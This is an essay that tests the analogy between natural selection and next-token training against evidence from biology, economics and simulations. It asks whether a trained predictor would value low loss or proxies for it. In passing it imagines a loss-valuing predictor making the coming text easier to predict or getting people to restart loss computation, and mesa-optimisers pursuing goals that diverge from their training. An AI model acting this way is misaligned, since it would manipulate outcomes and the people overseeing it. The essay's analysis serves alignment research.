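# Inclusive fitness and next-token loss: where the analogy between evolution and training a predictor breaks down

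## The analogy and the two processes it compares

The evolution analogy is an argument in AI safety about what a trained AI system might come to want. Natural selection shaped the human brain according to its effects on the spread of genes, yet most people do not aim to spread their genes. They want food, company and often children, and many use contraception. Many writers infer that an artificial neural network, which training repeatedly adjusts to improve a numerical score, need not care about that score either.

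The argument usually covers AI systems of every kind. A narrower version concerns predictors, which are networks trained only to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in existing text. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, all begin as predictors. Training pushes a predictor towards low next-token loss, which measures how badly it predicts. The question is whether the predictor would then value low loss.

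### The argument in steps

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critical post on the discussion forum LessWrong, restates the argument in terms of a loss function. Here is that argument applied to a predictor, with its hidden premise written out.

1. Natural selection shaped human minds according to inclusive fitness, roughly their effect on the spread of their genes.
2. Human minds mostly do not value inclusive fitness.
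3. Training shapes a predictor according to next-token loss, and it resembles natural selection in the respects that matter.
4. Therefore a predictor need not value low next-token loss.

On the weakest reading of "need not", the conclusion is that a process that selects things by some criterion can produce something with goals other than meeting that criterion. A single example is enough to establish this, and the LessWrong post accepts it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the comparison much of its technical vocabulary but claimed little for it. They call it an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and they warn in a footnote that they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

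Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the analogy to support a much stronger claim. In 2022 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to go badly. The list treats humans as the only known case of an outer optimisation process producing general intelligence, and Yudkowsky expects the same mismatch to happen again, partly on theoretical grounds. He therefore needs the analogy to show that a predictor probably will not value low loss, and all the extra support for that conclusion has to come from the third premise. One case shows that a mismatch can happen, but it supports a prediction about a second case only if whatever caused the mismatch in humans is also present there.

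### Inclusive fitness

William Hamilton introduced inclusive fitness in 1964, in work on why animals sometimes help others to their own disadvantage. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, explains it as a property of an individual organism, the sum of its behaviour's effects on its own and others' reproductive success, weighted by relatedness. Hamilton calculated it by starting with the number of adult offspring the organism produces and removing the effects of its neighbours' help or harm. He then added the organism's own effects on each neighbour's reproduction, multiplied by their coefficient of relatedness, which is about 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

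Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which natural selection makes a trait more common:

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the reduction in the actor's own reproduction, *b* is the increase in the recipient's, and *r* is the relatedness between the two.

Red squirrels live alone on defended territories, so a mother who adopts an orphan gains none of the group-size benefits that complicate the calculation in social species. *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels* (Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues, 2010) reports five adoptions among 2,230 litters over 19 years in Yukon, Canada. In one, a mother with four young of her own took in a fifth, whose relatedness to her (*r*) the researchers estimated from DNA at 0.368. An extra juvenile lowers the chance that each of the others survives to spring. The published figures imply a loss to the mother of about 0.070, with her own young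 weighted by their relatedness of one half, and a survival chance for the orphan (*b*) of about 0.212. So *rb* is 0.368 × 0.212, or about 0.078. This exceeds the loss, so the adoption raised her inclusive fitness by roughly 0.008.

Two other mothers, each with three young, had a related orphan nearby and did not adopt it. The family tree put their relatedness to the orphans at 0.125 or more. At that minimum, *rb* is about 0.031, below the cost of about 0.053, so the rule predicts that they would not adopt. The one adoption satisfied the rule only narrowly, though. The family tree alone guaranteed a relatedness of only 0.25, at which *rb* would have been 0.053 and adoption would have broken the rule, and the DNA estimate has a standard error of 0.158.

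Squirrels do not do this calculation themselves. Gorrell and colleagues suggest that a female judges her relatedness to an orphan by having recognised its mother while she was alive, though they had not yet tested this. Long-tailed tits, small birds that often help to feed another pair's chicks after losing their own nest, also rely on a cue. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, report that the birds recognise kin by calls they learn while growing up, and that a substantial share of helpers feed unrelated broods. An animal's behaviour can satisfy Hamilton's rule on average even if the animal is responding to a cue that only tends to accompany relatedness.

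Inclusive fitness is also less exact than its formula suggests. To treat it as a property of one organism, a biologist must assume that every animal's reproductive success divides into separate contributions, each due to a single actor. Birch argues that real populations are unlikely to meet this assumption exactly, though they meet it approximately when selection is weak. In his list for MIRI, Yudkowsky describes inclusive fitness as a "very exact, very simple loss function", but that description fits next-token loss better.

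### Next-token training

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A modern language model has billions or more of them. Training a predictor starts with random weights and a very large body of text, then repeats the same cycle many times.

1. A program cuts the text into tokens and feeds the network a stretch of it.
2. At each position the network computes, from the tokens so far, a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This computation from input to probabilities is a forward pass.
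3. The program looks up the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. The negative logarithm of that probability is the loss.
4. The program averages the loss over many tokens and computes its gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change with each weight.
5. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose the text reads "The ship left the harbour at dawn" and the network is predicting the token after "The ship left the". For simplicity, assume only four tokens are possible, and the network gives "port" a probability of 0.5, "harbour" 0.25, "quay" 0.15 and "dock" 0.10. The next token is "harbour", so the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39 nats (the nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). If the next token had been "port", the loss would have been 0.69 nats, and if it had been "dock", 2.30.

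Only a network that gave "harbour" a probability of 1 would have had a loss of zero, and no network can do that for every word of unfamiliar text, because the earlier words do not determine the next one. If those four words follow "The ship left the" in the proportions 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, the lowest possible average loss is about 1.21 nats, and a network can reach it only by outputting exactly those proportions. A network therefore achieves low loss on a fixed text by forecasting accurately.

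During training the text stays fixed, an arrangement that machine-learning researchers call teacher forcing. However much probability the network gave to "port", its next prediction starts from the real text, "The ship left the harbour", not from "The ship left the port". When people use the network to generate text, a program instead draws a token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the result back in, so each later prediction depends on the network's earlier output.

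Most language models in public use have also gone through reinforcement learning, in which the network produces outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more frequent. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, another LessWrong post, says that developers usually choose the text for the prediction stage first and later design the reward models (networks that score answers) and practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may well create goals that prediction did not. Whether a network values low next-token loss is a question about the prediction stage, so "predictor" here means a network before any reinforcement learning, and the behavior of a finished chatbot is only indirect evidence on that question.

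### Matching the parts

The third premise requires that the two processes resemble each other, so it helps to pair off their parts.

| Evolution | Next-token training | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | Weights | Partly. Both persist from one step of the outer process to the next. But a genome guides the growth of a brain that then learns, while weights fix the network's computation directly. |
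| Organism | The network with its current weights | Partly. Selection works on many organisms living at once, while a training run usually adjusts one network. |
| Brain | Forward pass | Partly. Both turn inputs into outputs. A brain's connections change with experience, while the weights stay the same throughout a forward pass. |
| Generation | Weight update | Partly. Each is one step of the outer process, but a generation contains whole lifetimes of learning. |
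| Inclusive fitness | Next-token loss, with the sign reversed | Partly. The formula for the loss never changes, while the traits that raise fitness depend on surroundings and on other organisms. |
| Ancestral environment | Training text | Partly. Developers choose the text. |
| Random mutation | None | No clean match. Training computes which way to move each weight. |
| Learning during a lifetime | None | No clean match. Candidates include the training run itself and the use a network makes of examples in its input. |

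Critics of the analogy focus on its pairing of the genome with a model's weights. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution produces a type of organism, while a training run produces an actual AI. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion learning steps for each step of natural selection, conservatively assuming two updates a second over a 20-year generation. What the brain learns is lost when the person dies, except for what culture passes on. Training a predictor has no separate learning process nested inside it, since it adjusts the same weights that make the predictions.

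Someone could therefore match the weights to the connections in a brain, and training to the learning of one lifetime. Next-token loss would then correspond to whatever signals drive learning in the brain, and inclusive fitness would have no counterpart. Neither pairing is entirely correct, and a writer's conclusions depend largely on which one they adopt.

Fitness and loss also differ in how stable they are over time. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* points out that evolution keeps changing its selection criteria, whereas people training an image classifier would keep theirs constant. Next-token loss also stays constant throughout training, even if developers vary the mix of text. If shifting selection pressures caused part of the gap between human values and fitness, that part has no obvious equivalent in a predictor.

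### What it would mean for a network to value its loss

A terminal value is something that a system pursues for its own sake. Most people pursue money as a means, and would stop if it no longer bought anything. We can tell the two apart by imagining a situation in which the thing is separated from what usually comes with it. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this test to parental love. Suppose your children were going to move from biological bodies to silicon, and would no longer have genomes. Would almost everything you cared about be lost? A parent who answers "no" values the children themselves rather than their genes.

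A proxy is something a system pursues that merely correlated with the training objective during selection. Sweetness, for example, indicated nourishing food to human ancestors, and people now seek it in drinks that contain no sugar.

It is harder to say what would count as a value in a network. Hubinger and colleagues use a strict standard, under which a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Good results are not enough to meet this standard. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because the search was done by its designer.

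By this standard, a loss-valuing predictor would represent low loss internally, work out which probabilities would achieve it, and output them for that reason. A data-modelling predictor computes what comes next from patterns in the text without representing low loss as a goal, much as a pocket calculator adds correctly without aiming at correct sums. Both are idealised, and a real network could fall between them. Hubinger and colleagues leave it unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for coherent goals, so a network might conceivably pursue low loss through a looser mechanism than the one they define.

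The training record does not show whether a predictor is loss-valuing or data-modelling, because low loss on a fixed text requires accurate probabilities and both types produce them. They would behave differently only where a predictor could achieve low loss by some means other than accurate forecasting, for example by making the coming text easier to predict. Only a loss-valuing predictor would have a reason to use such a means, if it knew of one.

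The phrase "values low loss" is also ambiguous. A network might value a low result from the training program's loss calculation, or it might value giving high probability to whatever comes next. During training, giving higher probability to what comes next lowers the calculated loss. After training, ordinarily no program computes a loss while the model is answering a question. A network that valued the low result would then have nothing to pursue unless it could get someone to start computing losses again, whereas one that valued accurate prediction could carry on as before. Both would count as loss-valuing predictors, but they would be quite different to deal with.

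### Two conclusions that often run together

People who discuss the analogy tend to move from the claim that a network will not value its training objective to the claim that it will value something else. These are separate claims, and the evidence for them differs.

*Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes both. Its example is an AI that has learned to paint a barn red but need not care about red barns. The AI might instead prefer moving its arm smoothly or getting approving looks from the owner, and most likely it has many preferences that together happen to produce barn-painting. Hubinger and colleagues use a simpler case, an agent that learns to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the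 agent might head for the doors or for the red objects, since both goals fit its behaviour in the old mazes equally well.

The examples show that training performance does not determine which goal a system has. They do not show that a system has a goal, because both begin with one that acts in order to bring something about. Hubinger and colleagues say explicitly that the algorithm training finds may not be an optimiser, in which case it has no objective of its own. Natural selection shaped plants by inclusive fitness just as it shaped humans, yet plants value neither fitness nor a proxy for it. They carry out responses that selection built in. Getting from "it will not value low loss" to "it will value something else" therefore requires the additional premise that a predictor is more like a human than like a plant in this respect.

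For the same reason, showing that the analogy fails does not settle what kind of network training produces. The implications depend on where it fails. Suppose humans ended up valuing proxies for genetic fitness because of an obstacle specific to evolution, such as ancestral humans lacking the concept of fitness. A predictor trained on explanations of next-token loss does not face that obstacle, so training would be more likely to produce a predictor that values low loss. The third premise would then be false in a way that gives reason to doubt the conclusion.

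The analogy could also fail because the predictor has no terminal values at all. Humans may have terminal values because they are animals that must act, over years, to get food and raise young, whereas a predictor under teacher forcing never acts on anything during its training. This difference would make it more likely that the predictor models its data without having terminal values. In that case, the third premise would again be false. The conclusion that the predictor does not value low loss would still be true, but the claim that it values something else would be false.

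The analogy's failure might instead support no conclusion at all. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* attacks the argument but partly agrees with the conclusion people use it to support. Pope takes a stricter position when discussing whether AI abilities will jump as suddenly as human abilities did. Pope argues that if we understand the mechanism behind the human jump, and AI development lacks that mechanism, we should not use evolution in the forecast, even as an illustration. Applied to values, the same reasoning would make the probability of a loss-valuing predictor depend only on other evidence. The LessWrong post argues that we now have better evidence from how trained networks behave on unfamiliar inputs, and that even poor evidence of this direct kind should outweigh a comparison as broad as the one with natural selection.

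## Why humans do not value inclusive fitness, and whether they do

The argument's second premise is that human minds mostly do not value inclusive fitness. Many writers on AI treat this as obvious, but some dispute it. The reasons humans might not value fitness matter as much as whether the premise is true, because the analogy extends to a predictor only where the same reasons apply.

### Executing adaptations

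Biologists argued about this premise well before AI researchers did. In the 1980s many students of behaviour treated animals and people as if they were trying, consciously or not, to maximise their fitness. Robin Dunbar, for example, suggested that the different social strategies within a species come from applying a single rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", in different circumstances. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, the anthropologist Symons (1990) replied that no brain could run on such a rule, any more than a chess program could consist only of the instruction "win". A brain needs mechanisms for particular problems, such as recognising faces or avoiding poisonous food. Each mechanism spread because, in past environments, it helped the genes that built it.

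John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, describe organisms as executing adaptations, which are traits that spread because they solved a recurring problem for the organisms' ancestors. In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), they argue that the rival view, that organisms try to maximise fitness, confuses two levels. Natural selection is a feedback process, so it looks somewhat like the pursuit of a goal, and some mechanisms in the brain do pursue goals. People can then easily infer from "evolution maximises fitness" that organisms try to maximise it.

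Their best example comes from the Israeli kibbutzim, collective settlements where unrelated children grew up together in small groups from early childhood. As adults, they showed little sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides attribute this to a mechanism that dampens sexual interest between people who spent early childhood in close contact. For most of human history such people were usually siblings, so the mechanism reduced inbreeding. In a kibbutz it ruled out suitable partners nearby. The young adults knew they were not related, and someone working out how to maximise fitness would have used that knowledge.

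Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* brought this idea to many of the people who now write about AI. His example is the sense of taste. Taste buds have not changed in fifty thousand years, yet a scoop of ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors ate.

Symons describes a more harmful case. The Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, had only recently acquired tobacco and cannabis when an anthropologist studied them in the 1980s. About half the men and a third of the women smoked. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day to get enough to last 12 hours. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, and poorer men were less likely to marry. Symons sees no reason to expect smoking to have a hidden reproductive benefit, because these drugs act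 on brain mechanisms that evolved without them. A researcher who assumes that people maximise fitness would have to look for one.

The chess comparison proves less than Symons wants, because it rules out only a brain that contains the goal of fitness and nothing else. A brain could still have fitness as its goal along with the perception, memory and planning needed to pursue it. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind announced in 2017, learned to play chess extremely well from only the rules and the results of games against itself, although it needed millions of games. The comparison therefore doesn't explain why selection favoured brains with many narrower goals over brains that aimed at fitness.

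### Two models of why selection favours proxies

Economists use "utility" for the strength of a person's preference for an outcome, and they ask why people get utility from anything other than successful descendants. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) argue in *Information, evolution and utility* that a liking for food or sex can correct for an organism's mistaken beliefs.

The agent in their model decides once whether to accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. It succeeds if it survives long enough to reproduce, which happens with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects. The agent doesn't know *p* or *q*. It gets a noisy signal of each and must use the same rule to turn every signal into an estimate. Its estimate of *p* − *q* is *δ*.

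Success gives the agent a utility of 1. The act of accepting may give it some further utility *y*, which stands for the pleasure of eating. The agent therefore accepts whenever

*δ* + *y* > 0.

Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the value of *y* that gives the agent its best chance of success satisfies

E[*p* − *q* | *δ* = −*y*] = 0.

The agent is indifferent between eating and not eating when *δ* equals −*y*. The equation requires that the two choices really are equally good on average in these borderline cases. If the agent's estimates are accurate in these cases, the best *y* is zero, and selection favours an agent that cares only about success. If the agent tends to underrate food in these cases, selection favours one that enjoys eating.

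In one of their examples, an agent that goes without food succeeds with probability 1/3. If it eats, its probability of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent perceives that probability exactly. But its estimate of its chance without food is just a random number between 0 and 1, which it takes at face value. That estimate averages one-half, so the agent turns down food too often. The best value of *y*, its taste for food, is 1/3. With no taste for food the agent succeeds 50% of the time, and with the best taste for food about 52.5%. An agent that knew both probabilities exactly would succeed 55.6% of the time.

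Samuelson and Swinkels use the example of carrots to explain why selection would not simply improve the agent's beliefs. If people differ slightly in how much they like carrots, selection will favor the degree of liking that leads to the most descendants, however complicated the chemistry that connects carrots to health. Evolving innate knowledge of vitamin A and everything it does in the body would take a far longer process of trial and error. Nor could anyone learn the connection between a nutrient and healthy births quickly enough for the knowledge to be useful.

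The economists' result also predicts which things people will enjoy for their own sake. People do not need to enjoy an action in itself if they already understand what it leads to. Someone who likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it does not need to enjoy courtship for its own sake. Conversely, urges should be strongest where people's judgement is least reliable. Most of us can resist the urge to blink for only a few seconds, for example, and we are unlikely ever to have good evidence that we should resist it for longer.

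*Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a seminar abstract from Simon Fraser University, describes a similar division of knowledge. A long evolutionary history has established that food is good for people, but only the individual knows where to find food today. A built-in desire for food, combined with this local knowledge, can then produce the best choice.

However, the agent in the model still gets utility from success itself, and Samuelson and Swinkels note that an agent without this utility would do strictly worse. So the model predicts people who want food and sex and also want to reproduce. This explains why people value things other than fitness, but the evolution analogy also needs an explanation of why most people give fitness as such no weight at all. One possibility is that our ancestors had no concept of fitness, and so could not desire it.

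In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) tested the same question in simulation, using simple reinforcement learning agents. They distinguished the reward an agent learned from during its life from fitness, the score the researchers gave to its whole life afterwards. They then searched for the reward function that led to the highest average fitness when agents learned from it.

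In the first experiment, the agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, which barriers with gaps in them divided into four areas. One corner held food and another held water, and the corners varied from one environment to the next. Eating relieved the agent's hunger for one time step, and each step without hunger added one point of fitness. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After drinking, the agent became thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step.

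The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. Each assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

This reward penalises thirst, which has no direct effect on fitness. Agents spent nearly all their time hungry, so the figures in the top row mattered most, and in that row being thirsty lowered the reward by another 0.04. Many reward functions led to higher fitness than the best one that depended only on whether the agent had just gained fitness, and all of these better ones penalised agents for being thirsty while hungry. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal, because when it was too large, agents drank so often that they did not eat enough.

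In the second experiment the food was inside boxes, and an agent had to open a box and eat at once before the food escaped. In one version no food appeared until halfway through a life of 20,000 steps, so for the first 10,000 steps nothing the agent did could raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions for this version made opening a box mildly rewarding in itself. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes. They already knew how to get food when it appeared, while agents rewarded only for fitness had to start learning then.

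Rewarding fitness alone did worse because the agents had too little time to learn. They could register every meal, so they knew when they had gained fitness, and their learning method would have found the best behaviour eventually, given unlimited experience. But a lifetime in the first experiment was 75,000 steps, and an agent rewarded only for eating spent too many of them discovering that water mattered. So an agent that learns slowly, or does not live long, can achieve more fitness by caring about something else as well.

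These worlds are very simple, and the researchers found the best rewards by trying every candidate, which natural selection cannot do. The best reward in the water experiment still gave by far its highest values to being fed, so the proxy supplemented the thing that counted rather than replacing it, as in the economists' model.

### What people do about having children

Human fertility is the usual evidence that people do not maximise fitness. Liu and Lummaa (2013) report that the average number of children per woman fell from more than four to around two in countries that have gone through the fertility transition. They credit Daniel Vining with turning this into a challenge for evolutionary biology. In 1986 Vining pointed out that high-status families in such societies were not using their greater resources to have more children.

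Symons argues that most people in industrial societies knowingly have far fewer children than they could. They know of couples much like themselves, with ordinary incomes, who have very large families, but few choose to copy them. This knowledge matters because low fertility alone would not show that people have other priorities, since they might be mistaken about what is possible.

Contraception is weaker evidence against the idea that humans value inclusive fitness than people often assume. It lets couples have sex without having children, which suggests that they value sex for its own sake. But human children need years of care, so having as many as possible does not always produce the most surviving descendants. A couple who use contraception to space their births could be raising their fitness.

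The rarity of sperm donation is harder to explain away. A man who cared above all about spreading his genes would be eager to donate, since other people would raise the children. Yet few men apply, even though many sperm banks pay donors. Medical screening and legal limits on the number of families per donor reduce donations, but they don't explain why so few men apply.

A defender of fitness maximisation could also explain small families by arguing that parents with few children invest more in each, so the children become richer and their wealth eventually brings more descendants. Collins's *Socioeconomic status versus fitness* explains that this requires two things. Having fewer children must raise the social and economic position of those children, and that higher position must lead to more children in a later generation.

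Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested this with records of 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929, and of their descendants. According to the Royal Society's summary of the study (2012), having few children improved the social and economic success of descendants across up to four generations, but reduced the total number of long-term descendants. The first part of the idea therefore held up, but the second did not, because the extra wealth did not lead to more children.

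The study covers a single rich country, and family sizes were not randomly assigned. It also counts only a person's own descendants, while inclusive fitness includes help given to other relatives. Still, it removes the most plausible way of describing small modern families as a long-term plan for fitness. The Swedish parents behaved as we would expect if they cared about how well their children did in life. That concern would usually have served fitness in the past, but it did not in this case.

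### The case that evolution succeeded

The size of the human population is the obvious evidence on the other side. Tooby himself remarked to Symons that people cannot have behaved too maladaptively since the invention of farming, because there are many more of them than before. Jacob Cannell turns this into an argument about AI in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). Cannell measures evolution's success with humans by the number of copies of their genes, and puts that success at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. Cannell adds that if intelligence tended to make species stop reproducing, we might expect to find ruins left by extinct intelligent species, and we do not.

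Commenters objected that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large numbers. One, writing as TekhneMakre, imagined a gene A that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than others of their species, while every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Suppose that carriers always have 5% more offspring than non-carriers, and that everyone's offspring fall by up to 10% as the gene spreads. When A is rare, non-carriers have 2.00 offspring on average and carriers about 2.10. Once everybody carries A, everybody has 1.89. The gene takes over even though it shrinks the population. A gene B with the opposite effects would disappear, even though it would have made the species more numerous.

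Cannell replied that selection also happens among groups, so a gene that is too harmful can die out with the population that carries it. This does occur, but TekhneMakre answered that most selection comes from competition between genes within a population, which is the standard view in biology. Judged by success in that competition, a couple who choose to have one child when they could have had five are failing, however many humans there are.

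The two sides differ less than it seems, though, about what systems come to value. Cannell accepts that evolution did not give people the goal of maximising fitness, and suspects that such a design would have failed. The two sides disagree about whether this matters when humans have done so well by the measure of fitness. Cannell's position implies that an outer process can produce a system that scores very well without valuing the score. A data-modelling predictor with very low loss would be another such system.

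Cannell also argues that some people do consciously pursue something close to fitness, citing the old nobility's concern with bloodlines. If other motives no longer led people to have children, genes that encourage this motive would spread. That may happen over many generations. Until it does, such people are exceptions that the word "mostly" in the premise already allows for.

Kaj Sotala raised a different objection in a 2023 post, *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. Sotala argues that selection acts at any given time on particular traits, such as running speed or an attachment to one's young. Fitness is biologists' measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, and evolution never selected for wanting it. People do want many of the things that selection acted on, including food, sex, status and children, so on this account humans turned out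 roughly as they were selected to be.

Tooby and Cosmides support part of this with a technical argument. In a sexually reproducing species, different sets of genes within one body can spread by conflicting means, so no behaviour is best for all of them. They conclude that fitness is a property of genes and designs, not individuals, and that it refers to the result those genes and designs would be expected to produce. If so, it is unclear exactly what an individual who "valued fitness" would be trying to increase.

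Sotala's argument changes how we should describe the human case, but it does not make the premise false, since a person who wants food, sex and children still does not want fitness. Soares, who defends the premise in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, accepts that evolution cannot want anything, but thinks this makes matters no better. Someone who does not care about spreading genes will not start caring on learning that evolution had no clear intention. Sotala's argument does weaken the comparison with a predictor, because training targets next-token loss in a way that selection may never have targeted fitness.

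### Whether caring about family counts

Many people first respond to the claim that humans do not value inclusive fitness by saying that they care a great deal about their children, siblings and cousins. Inclusive fitness counts exactly these people, and Hamilton's rule predicts that we should care more about closer relatives. This raises the question of whether caring about relatives is close enough to valuing inclusive fitness.

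Soares agrees that people care about their children, but asks what they would give up for fitness itself. Suppose someone offered to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculating module that did the same job better, such as leading you to settle in safe places with plenty of food. The change would not make you less attractive to partners. Soares expects most people to refuse, and not because they have worked out how many grandchildren they would lose. In a harsher version, you die now and a machine made from your atoms spreads your genes as its only task, which should delight anyone who values inclusive fitness above everything else.

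An obvious weakness of this evidence is that a person who did maximise fitness might have good reason to refuse such offers in public, since accepting them would alarm potential partners and allies. The thought experiments persuade mainly because readers can privately ask themselves what they would do. Soares also concedes that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase a person's fitness, since selection would probably have produced it already. Our motives are therefore closer to fitness than the examples suggest, but they still differ from it, and the examples are cases where the difference shows.

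Some of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a maximiser. *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers* started from the idea that a maximiser is anything that tries its best to reach a target, so someone who relies on proxies would count as a mediocre maximiser. The author, confused about what an optimiser is, withdrew the post after discussion. If pursuing proxies is enough, then nearly every animal maximises fitness, and the term no longer separates an animal that values fitness from one that merely tends to achieve it, which is the distinction the question about predictors depends on.

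So the premise that humans do not value inclusive fitness is true of most people if it means valuing fitness as a terminal value. But people do care about things connected with fitness. Their love of their children is among their strongest motives, and it correlates closely with fitness in most circumstances.

### Candidate causes

At least five features of the human case could explain why people came to value proxies instead of fitness. They could all have operated together, and the evidence does not show how much each contributed.

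1. Feedback was sparse and delayed. A person has only a few children, over decades, and the number who survive depends on thousands of earlier choices. Samuelson and Swinkels describe work by Arthur Robson, another economist, in which agents that care only about descendants have too few results to learn from. Agents that also care about particular nutrients can learn something from every meal. Singh and colleagues found the same advantage in agents that disliked thirst.

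2. Organisms could not observe fitness. The mechanism behind the kibbutz findings responds to shared childhoods because the brain has no direct way to detect shared genes. Symons makes the same point about age. Selection could not produce a mechanism that detects a potential partner's age itself, only one that responds to visible signs that went with age in the past. But the simulated agents did better with proxies even though they could register every gain in fitness, so proxies can be useful without this cause.

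3. A separate learning process formed people's values. Selection shaped the brain's reward systems, and each person then learned what to want from experience. Singh and colleagues built both stages into their simulations. The search over rewards captured what was true in every environment, such as the importance of water, and each agent's learning captured where the water was. With two stages, values can depart from fitness at either one. The limited amount of information that a genome can hold may have left no alternative.

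4. Our ancestors had no concept of fitness. It is hard to see how anyone could have wanted fitness for its own sake before people could think about it. This cause fills a gap left by the two models, since both predict agents that value proxies and something close to fitness as well. It also no longer applies to anyone who has learned some biology.

5. The environment changed. Morris, in *Be fruitful and multiply*, defines evolutionary mismatch as what happens when an organism that evolved in one environment meets a change that affects its health or fitness. Ice cream, tobacco and reliable contraception are changes of this kind. They explain why human behaviour now departs so far from fitness, but they probably did not create the values behind it. People who lived before contraception presumably enjoyed sex for its own sake too, and it led to children anyway. An observer who watched only those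 people could not have told from their behaviour whether they valued fitness or its proxies.

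## The case that the analogy carries over to predictors

People who think the analogy applies to predictors draw on some of these causes, but their main argument is more general. Natural selection and network training both respond to what a system does, and many different motives can lead to the same behaviour. If that is enough to explain why humans do not value fitness, we should expect a predictor not to value low loss either.

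### From behaviour to motives

Hubinger and colleagues describe training as a search through possible networks. They call the search process, such as repeated weight updates, the base optimiser. It may find a network that itself plans towards a goal, which they call a mesa-optimiser (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*). Programmers choose the score that guides the search, but they do not write the network's goal, which is whatever happened to produce good scores in training. After training, the score plays no further part in what the network does, so in a new situation a goal that used to fit the score can lead to behaviour that would score badly. The network may still pursue that goal with all the skill it gained in training.

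The core of the argument runs as follows.

1. Training adjusts a network according to its outputs on the training data.
2. Many motives, including a desire for a good score, would lead to the same outputs on that data.
3. The score therefore cannot favour a desire for a good score over the other motives.
4. The network will probably end up with whichever motive the search finds most easily.
5. A desire for a good score is rarely the easiest to find.

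The case depends mostly on the fifth point. In his list for MIRI, Yudkowsky predicts that the first high-scoring designs a limited search finds will not be ones that want the score. He gives little theoretical explanation there. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to his 2025 book with Soares, explains it more fully, using squirrels as an example.

A squirrel that hoarded nuts as part of a plan to pass on its genes would need to understand how winter, hunger and mating are connected. Its ancestors had to survive winters long before any squirrel's brain could do that. An urge to bury nuts required no such understanding, so the urge evolved first. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent, which makes repeated small changes to a model's weights, also tends to produce whatever mechanism most easily makes behaviour more useful straight away.

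The squirrel story fits a predictor quite well. A new network has random weights, and the easiest early improvements are to give common tokens more probability and to learn which tokens often follow which. Neither requires the network to represent its loss. By the time a network could represent its loss, it would already have a lot of machinery that predicts well without that representation. A desire for low loss would then reduce the loss only if it improved the predictions, and it is not obvious that it would.

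Yudkowsky also argues in his list that training should correct a system's abilities more reliably than its goals. When a system has a false belief, its predictions fail, and training can correct whatever produced the belief. Training doesn't correct goals in this way as long as they lead to good behaviour on the training cases. Soares makes a similar argument in his 2022 post *A central AI alignment problem*, where he compares accurate thinking to a well that systems slide into. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because those lessons share a simple logical structure. But that structure doesn't determine what the thinking is for, and nothing comparable pulls a system towards the goal its trainers had in mind.

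This division is odd for a predictor, because accuracy is both the ability that training corrects and what the loss measures. A predictor could keep predicting unfamiliar text well whatever it valued, or even if it valued nothing. So on Yudkowsky and Soares's account, we should expect a system that is very good at achieving low loss but does not want to achieve it.

Another argument on Yudkowsky's list applies less well to predictors. He argues that nobody knows how to use a loss function to make a system care about particular things in the outside world. If current methods can instil any chosen goal, he thinks, that goal will be a direct function of the system's inputs or rewards. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants an AI to care about human welfare, but next-token loss is a direct function of the network's output and the next token. If training can reliably instil any goal, low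 loss should be one of the easier ones, so this argument gives no reason to doubt that a predictor would value low loss.

Soares also argues that understanding fitness did not lead humans to adopt it as their goal. People can now reason about how eating helps spread their genes, but that reasoning has not replaced their enjoyment of food. Soares adds that clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but show no similar eagerness to replace their desires with the pursuit of fitness. By the same reasoning, a predictor that learned about next-token loss late in training would have no more reason to adopt it as a goal than a biology student has to adopt fitness.

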